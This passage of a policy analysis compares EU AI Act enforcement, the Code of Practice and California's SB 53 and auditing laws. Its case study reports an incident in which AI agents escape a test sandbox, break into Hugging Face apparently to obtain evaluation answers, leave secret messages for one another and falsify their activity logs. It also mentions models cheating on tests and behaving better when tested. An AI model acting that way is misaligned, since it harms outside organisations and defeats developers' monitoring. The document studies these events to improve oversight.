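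Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds in 50% of simulated attacks on a small company network, and a new model succeeds in 40%. The Code requires a safety margin because testing may not have revealed everything the model can do. If the developer has set the margin at 15 percentage points, it must treat the model as if it scored 55% and apply the extra safeguards.

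The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges all the systemic risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and where necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. This is much stricter than SB 53, which lets a developer promise only to "consider" safeguards. But the developer still chooses the 50% and the 15 points. It must justify them to the AI Office and can revise them later if it records what changed and why.

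The Code's minimum security standard requires a developer to protect its models against insiders, including the model itself, and against outside criminals comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code covers foreign intelligence services, which can have far more time and money, only in a general category of other attackers the developer should expect.

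### Outside evaluation and the model report

Developers must normally test the model themselves and have independent evaluators test it too. The evaluators need suitable access, which can include a version with few or no safeguards. They also need enough time, which the Code sets at 20 business days or more for most tests. A developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluators may proceed without them, but must allow for the added uncertainty. It may also skip independent evaluation for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

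After release, developers must give some independent evaluators free access to the model. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. SB 53 has no similar protection for outside testers.

The developer submits the results to the AI Office in a model report, which must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion invalid. The report also includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the developer's plans for improving the model over the next six months. SB 53 does not require developers to give California this much detail.

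| Step | Deadline | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Two weeks after reaching the threshold, or learning that the model will | Notice of the model |
| Safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | Unredacted copy within five business days of approval |
| Model report | By release | Full report, except for what national security law protects |
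| Late model report | Up to 15 business days after release, if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith | Interim report first, with the reasons for releasing the model |
| Deliberate change that undermines the report | New assessment and updated report before the changed model's release | Updated report within five business days of approval |
| Regular update | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Updated report |

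The timing of the model report is the Code's biggest weakness as protection before harm. A developer can send the report on the day it releases the model, which may be too late if the model is open-weight. With permission, the developer can send the full test results about three weeks later. The voluntary American framework is stricter on timing, since it gives officials up to 30 days with the model itself before its release to other partners.

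The rules also only partly cover internal deployment. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Code requires lighter tests throughout training. But Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. It is therefore unclear how far the duties cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, and the company doesn't have to submit a model report until release.

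### Who has signed, and what signing changes

According to Kodama and Chen, signatories of the safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, but the Act binds it as well.

Signing the Code mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. A signatory can rely on the Code as evidence until official European standards replace it. A company that has not signed must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code measure by measure. According to the Commission's guidelines, such companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take commitments under the Code into account.

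Signing the Code gives a developer no immunity, and breaking it is not automatically an offence. The Commission would have to show that the signatory had infringed the Act itself, although a broken commitment would be strong evidence. Under SB 53, a large developer violates the law whenever it fails to follow its own framework, so the EU rules leave more room for argument in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a European developer can't avoid liability by writing a framework that promises very little, because Article 55 still requires it to reduce the risks.

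### The Commission's powers since August 2026

During the first year, the Commission could advise companies but not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules, usually starting with a request for documents and information.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before the evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to appoint independent experts and to demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The article does not limit evaluations to released models, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission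 can evaluate models before release.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk, the Commission can also require measures to reduce that risk. It may first discuss the problem with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. The Commission can act without a court order, which California's attorney general would have needed to stop a release under SB 1047. The provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

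The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can incur it for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, refusing information or access, or ignoring a required measure. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company that skipped the $200 million precaution from the earlier example would expect to save money only if it put its chance of receiving the maximum fine below one in three. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, including start-ups with capable models and almost no sales, which SB 53 exempts from its heaviest duties.

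Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, and writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

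Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds details from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the Commission had not questioned some developers because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond.

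A good model report should already answer these questions. The Commission may have wanted to check the reports, or to learn about companies that hadn't sent adequate ones. It has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents.

### Between licensing and later accountability

The Act arguably amounts to licensing in practice. The Commission learns about a model early, can ask to test it, and can take it off the market. A developer that released a model over the AI Office's objections would risk a very large fine and the loss of its European customers. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the American government's request when no law required it to, so the Commission might also be able to delay a release with an informal request. A company that hasn't signed the Code is in an even weaker position, because it must satisfy the Commission that its methods are adequate.

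Unlike a licensing regime, the Act lets a developer release its model if the regulator does nothing, with no fixed waiting period. The Commission has to find a problem and build a case before it can require a change, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime. An understaffed Commission would therefore let too many models through.

Others could fairly describe the Act as supervised self-regulation, because the developer writes the framework, sets the thresholds, chooses the evaluators and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's contents also draw partly on existing company practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily, and collects passages from their documents relevant to each measure.

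Because the Code's rules are based on existing practice, companies know from experience that they can follow them, but the Code may do little to change how the most careful developers behave. Its main effect on them is to make their commitments harder to abandon. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause development because the promise was voluntary. If it made a similar change under the Code, it would have to explain to the AI Office why its risks were still acceptable, and the Commission could reject the explanation.

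Before release, the Act seems better described as supervised self-regulation, and it works much like SB 1047. After release, the Commission has the powers of a licensing authority that can revoke a licence. This arrangement suits closed models whose dangers become apparent gradually, because the company can still switch them off. It gives much less protection against harm that happens within days or comes from an open-weight model. Someone who holds the single-try view would want the AI Office to have the model report, and time to read it, before release.

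### Can the Commission check what it receives?

The part of the AI Office that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than three people per company if 15 companies fall under the systemic-risk rules. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, with much higher pay and faster hiring to attract specialists. The Omnibus says the Commission should give the AI Office adequate resources but sets no number.

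More staff would not solve every problem, because most of the evidence still comes from the developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter whose signatories included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing use and test results, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

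The five examples from each evaluation show how far a report can support such checks. They let a reviewer see whether a test was sensible and whether the developer scored the answers fairly. They reveal little about rare failures. If a model behaves dangerously in 1% of attempts, five random examples have only about a 5% chance of including one:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05

The AI Office would need about 300 examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for more examples and run its own tests, but someone has to decide which results look suspicious enough to justify the work. Even 300 honestly supplied examples would not help if the model detected the test and behaved better than usual.

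The AI Office could learn of a problem from several other sources. Outside evaluators can send it information without going through the developer. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public and reports from companies that build on the models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. Under the Omnibus, it can order inspections of company premises when it investigates AI systems that developers have built on their own models. It may use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act, which arguably include enforcing the rules for the models themselves.

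The Commission does not need to repeat every test a company reports, and regulators rarely do. A few unannounced evaluations a year could make false reporting risky for every developer, because the fines are large. But deterrence depends on companies believing the AI Office has the expertise to run these evaluations, and the enforcement steps it had made public by late November were requests for information.

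## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as a test of incident reporting

Incident reporting had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was evaluating how well the models could hack, in an internal environment that it had meant to keep off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and, as far as anyone knows, broke into Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation.

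Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The attack injured nobody, and the known financial damage was small.

Both companies made these announcements voluntarily. California had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, but the state later concluded that this incident did not qualify. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though European law did not clearly require it to. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

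### What California requires developers to report

SB 53, which the legislature narrowed before passing it, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
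- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York and Illinois laws, which are not yet in force, use the same four definitions. New York will allow 72 hours for a report.

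A California developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting section of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report could therefore be a single paragraph. The developer may amend it after learning more, but does not have to.

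Members of the public can also file reports through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the attack itself, although it had not named a developer when it published its account.

### Applying the California definition

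Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition to the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, within days of OpenAI's announcement. The first three categories require actual harm on a scale that nobody suffered, so only the deception category could apply. To qualify, the breach had to meet every element of that category.

In July, the evidence of deception was thin. The models had broken the rules of a test to get its answers, which looks like cheating OpenAI, but they might have used every means available without trying to hide it. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to a September report by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own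 activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Falsifying logs is close to the plain meaning of using deception to subvert monitoring, so the argument that this element was met is now much stronger.

The exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. Without some exception, a developer that deliberately provoked a model into deceiving it might have to report every successful test. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack a target it had set up, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* seems to read the exception too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena likewise think the breach arguably fell outside the exception.

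Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in a model, and a break-in with small losses falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control, and the breach involved both on a much smaller scale.

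The law does not define how large an increase in risk is material, so an engineer with 15 days to file would have little guidance. Suppose the breach showed that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by a developer's models was 0.3%, when the company had believed it was 0.1%. The risk would be three times what the company had thought but still small, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the increase was material.

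On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold". That was more than two weeks before METR's findings came out. A spokesperson for the office later defended the narrow reporting duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

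This is a fair reason to exclude a stolen laptop or a leaked password, but a poor one to exclude an attack by a company's own models, because the state set up the system to learn about that sort of event. Snow may still have been right about the law. If he was, the definition means a developer doesn't have to report anything until it has settled whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk of catastrophe has grown. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report should help answer these questions.

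Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The European definition and the Code's deadlines

The EU was an early mover on reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

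- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about them.

Taken alone, the list fits the Hugging Face breach only a little better than California's does. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion, so any disruption was reversible, and the damage to property seems to have been modest. The best argument for calling the breach a serious incident may be that it infringed fundamental rights, because EU law counts the protection of personal data among them, but in July it was still unclear whether the models had taken customers' data.

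The Code of Practice, whose safety chapter OpenAI has signed, is much more specific. It treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable event in its own right, and expressly includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to another system.

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
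| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the developer's response and the root cause. A regulator could learn much more from these reports than from California's four items.

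OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but it did not report at least one other incident involving its agents. According to independent security researchers, the agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. The researchers, not OpenAI, made this public in September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

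Euractiv also found that OpenAI had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. This suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. That reading would be defensible because the term is vague, but it could leave the AI Office unaware of an incident until an outsider discovers it.

### Why the next incident might not be reportable

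*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face breach but may not require one for future incidents. One piece of luck was that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, so there is little doubt that the Act's duties for models on the market apply to it. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not yet cover it.

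Some lawyers already argue that the Act's exclusion for research and development puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees, arguing that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

The Act's preamble gives some support to the broader reading. It exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. An attack that exposed other people's personal data would affect their rights. But a preamble guides interpretation and does not create duties, and the research exclusion is in the binding text. A company with an unreleased model therefore has a reasonable argument for not reporting such an attack, at least until a court rules.

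California's law clearly covers models in internal use, since the report has to state whether the incident involved one, but in most cases an incident must be reported only if it causes injury or death. The EU Code covers cyberattacks that injure nobody, but the EU AI Act, on which the Code is based, may not apply to an unreleased model. A break-in by an unreleased model might therefore not have to be reported under either system if the model injured nobody and concealed nothing.

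### Official inquiries

Reuters reported that the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case.

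Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The first question suggests that, four months after the breach, the Commission did not believe it had a full list of incidents.

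California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Under SB 53, he can investigate whether OpenAI broke its own safety framework, even if the company had no duty to report the hack. His power to subpoena internal documents may be more useful than the law's small penalties, since the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no such power.

Documents matter here because OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. METR and Redwood studied activity in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little about what OpenAI knew and when. Members of Congress have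 asked the company for key records, with little success. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

### Whether SB 1047 or a licence would have helped

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach because the bill could have been triggered in several ways. He is probably right about reporting. The breach fits at least two of the bill's categories of incident, a model acting on its own and a critical failure of controls, and neither requires deception or injury.

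Under SB 1047, the event would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI could have argued, as it can under SB 53, that a break-in with small losses did not increase that risk. But the argument would have been weaker, because SB 1047 did not require the increase to be material.

The bill's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference to the news in July, because OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did. It might have mattered more in May. If the activity that OpenAI noticed then had met the bill's definition, the attorney general could have heard about it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It may well not have met the definition, because agents using somebody else's website as a message board is strange but does not obviously increase the risk of mass casualties.

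It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Its ban on using dangerous models exempted reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was carrying out an evaluation. The state could have argued that a hacking test with the usual safety filters switched off is reasonable only with very strong containment, but it would probably have made that argument after the breach. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation supported the bill, thinks its audits and its duty to take precautions could have helped to prevent such incidents. An auditor might have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests, but the auditor's job would have been to check compliance with the bill and with OpenAI's own protocol, which might not have covered the weakness that the models found.

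A licence tied to public release would have come too late, because the attack began inside OpenAI and one of the models was unreleased. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was undergoing the federal government's informal review, which is similar to a release licence, during the period that METR and Redwood examined. That review dealt with who outside the company could use the model and did not control how the company tested it.

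A licence to train could have set conditions for such tests, but it could not sensibly have forbidden them, because a licensing authority needs the results to judge how dangerous a model is. The most useful preventive rule would probably have been a standard for how developers isolate test environments, who monitors them and how quickly someone can shut them down. California turned to mandatory standards later in the year.

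### Near misses as a trigger

If a law requires incident reports only after deaths, the government will receive reports only of disasters it would have heard about anyway. Reporting is valuable because it reveals smaller failures, especially on the many-try view, which depends on society learning from them. GovAI would therefore extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

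AI agents misbehave often. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report in which models "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tests. If every attempt were a reportable near miss, a developer running thousands of agents could send the state thousands of reports a week, and the important one might go unread. California's officials therefore have a reasonable case for resisting a duty to report everything.

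Arnold and Llerena would choose events by how much they are likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their candidates are events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. They would count theft of a model and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. They would also let an agency revise the list, because an event that is alarming in 2026 may be routine and well understood by 2028.

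"Unexpected" could be a risky test on its own, since a company that had come to expect its models to escape would have less to report. A more objective trigger might work better, such as requiring a notice whenever a model gains access to a computer system that its developer has not authorised it to use. An engineer could apply that rule without deciding whether the model was deceptive or how close the world had come to a catastrophe. The rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the German website if the agents merely posted on a page that was open to anyone.

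The amount of reporting work can vary with the seriousness of the event. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a simple notice first when a full report would distract engineers from containing the problem, then send the details once it is under control. Developers could combine lesser events in a periodic report. California's form collects little information compared with Arnold and Llerena's list of what a regulator should want to know about the Hugging Face breach. The list includes how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, how long detection took, how quickly OpenAI told those affected, and what would change before testing resumed.

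Any reporting duty that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that barely monitors its internal agents will discover few incidents and miss no deadlines. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment finds, and no rule sets a minimum for the assessment, the company gains by assessing less. A reporting law therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring, which is a rule that applies before harm occurs.

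### Evidence and confidentiality

Even a prompt report is of limited use if nobody can check it. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require reports without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. The EU Code is better on this point because it requires signatories to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years, but this doesn't help if the developer never recorded the evidence.

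Because logs were falsified in this case, preserving them is not enough. If agents can alter the record of what they did, investigators need a second record that the agents cannot reach. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, along with more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that the company under investigation could no longer choose which weeks investigators study.

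Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but it can stop others from learning from their incidents. California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information from the reports. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office will find it hard to include much detail without revealing which company was involved.

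A yearly summary is also slow. If one developer's test environment has a weakness, another's may have it too, and that developer needs to know within days. GovAI would have regulators share lessons across the industry and check that each developer has made its fixes. Arnold and Llerena add that states often lack the expertise to assess threats to national security, so restrictions on sharing can leave useful information with an agency that cannot act on it. They also defend public disclosure. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, outside researchers and employees of rival companies identified what was missing from its account.

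### Whether fear of lawsuits discourages reports

Liability and incident reporting can work against each other, because a candid report can help anyone who wants to sue. The public records exemption stops a journalist from obtaining a report from the state, but a claimant might still obtain the developer's own copy through discovery. Other companies will have noticed that the states suing OpenAI cite its admissions about the breach.

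Suppose a developer finds a near miss that nobody outside the company knows about, and its lawyers think reporting it would add two percentage points to the chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit. Reporting then has an expected cost of $2 million. The maximum penalty for failing to report under SB 53 is $1 million. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the state would find out, silence has an expected cost of $500,000, which is $1.5 million less than reporting. The EU's much larger fines could reverse the choice. If a company faced a maximum fine of $600 million, even a 1% chance of paying it would give silence an expected cost of $6 million, so reporting would be cheaper.

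Larger penalties are therefore one way to get companies to report, provided the duty is clear enough for a regulator to prove a breach, but they do less to make the reports candid. A company that fears a lawsuit can file on time and have its lawyers remove everything informative, as cyber insurers' lawyers have sometimes done with investigations.

Another answer is to protect companies that report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, and GovAI suggests trying similar arrangements to encourage early reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement does not prevent a claimant from using the facts in the report.

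A safe harbour could easily be too broad. If filing a report protected a developer from any lawsuit over the event, a careless company could avoid compensating its victims by filing one, and liability would stop deterring the harms it deters best. A safer rule would protect the report but still allow lawsuits over the conduct. Hugging Face could then sue OpenAI using its own server records, but not OpenAI's report.

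American aviation has arrangements of this kind. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Claimants suing for damages cannot use its conclusions about the cause as evidence, but they can use many of the facts its investigators collect, and airlines still pay for crashes.

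Protection is easiest to justify for near misses, where there is no victim whose claim it would weaken. It is harder to justify for the Hugging Face breach, in which an outside company suffered a real intrusion. Protection also conflicts with Gabriel Weil's plan for punitive damages, under which courts would make a developer that caused a small accident pay for the catastrophe it had risked. Those damages could be far larger than the actual loss, which would give developers a stronger incentive to conceal how the accident happened. A legislature that adopted Weil's plan would need either much higher penalties for hiding incidents or lower damages for developers that reported them early.

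## California in late 2026: auditors, mandatory standards and shutdown powers

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Over the next three months Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, ordered a review of the state's safety rules and published recommendations for much stricter ones. The recommendations are not law, and the auditing laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor.

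### OpenAI's request

OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and it did not support the law until Newsom had signed it.

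The company defined a serious incident narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to prove deception or a greater risk of catastrophe. It would probably not have covered a model that sabotaged OpenAI's own safety research, because no other organisation's security would be involved.

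OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety and security standards across the industry. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told the Guardian that people should prepare for persistent attacks from AI systems. He wanted a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a less flattering explanation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and could give OpenAI a "moat" against competition, though he accepts that the rules may still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often could not absorb compliance costs. It also says its new safeguards have been expensive and have delayed its research, so it would gain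 if rivals had to pay for similar ones.

The suspicion is reasonable, but if the monitoring duty had the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53's heaviest duties, it would mainly bind OpenAI's largest competitors, which can afford it. Binding rivals also serves safety, because a careful developer will fall behind a careless one unless the law imposes the same duties on both. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

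OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature left SB 53's definition of an incident unchanged.

### Registered auditors and verification organizations

On 9 September Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 regulates auditors who assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An auditor might check, for example, whether OpenAI had put in place the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex that it promised in its framework.

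The state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of these auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

Under SB 813, the same agency will designate independent verification organizations, which must have shown that they can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable measures and methods for doing so. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency considers their technical staff and their independence from the companies they assess, and it must have procedures for suspending or ending a designation. A verification organization could test whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, regardless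 of what OpenAI had promised about it.

Neither law requires developers to get an assessment. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire a verification organization or undergo a covered audit before developing or deploying a model, and gives these organizations no power to stop a release. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so it may create more work for California's auditors than California does. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, nonetheless told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", with the two laws laying the groundwork for later requirements.

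A verification organization may charge the company it assesses, but its payment cannot depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, though an assessor may still want to please a client that could hire someone else next year. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law is weaker and bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way.

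The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would create its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could make the rules more fragmented. A company might then pay several auditors to check much the same thing. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency, where practicable, to follow existing audit standards and accept audits companies have already had for similar purposes. The objection would be much stronger if California made the audits mandatory, because voluntary audits add little burden for developers.

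### How SB 813 lost its protection from lawsuits

SB 813 began as a bill to limit liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer and companies that used it could have raised the certification as a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

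The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee also worried that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, believed that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were qualified to certify.

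The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, persuasively objected that a company can already argue in court that it took reasonable care by meeting a good safety standard. The defence would have made the most difference where the certifier's standard was poor, which is where victims most need to be able to sue.

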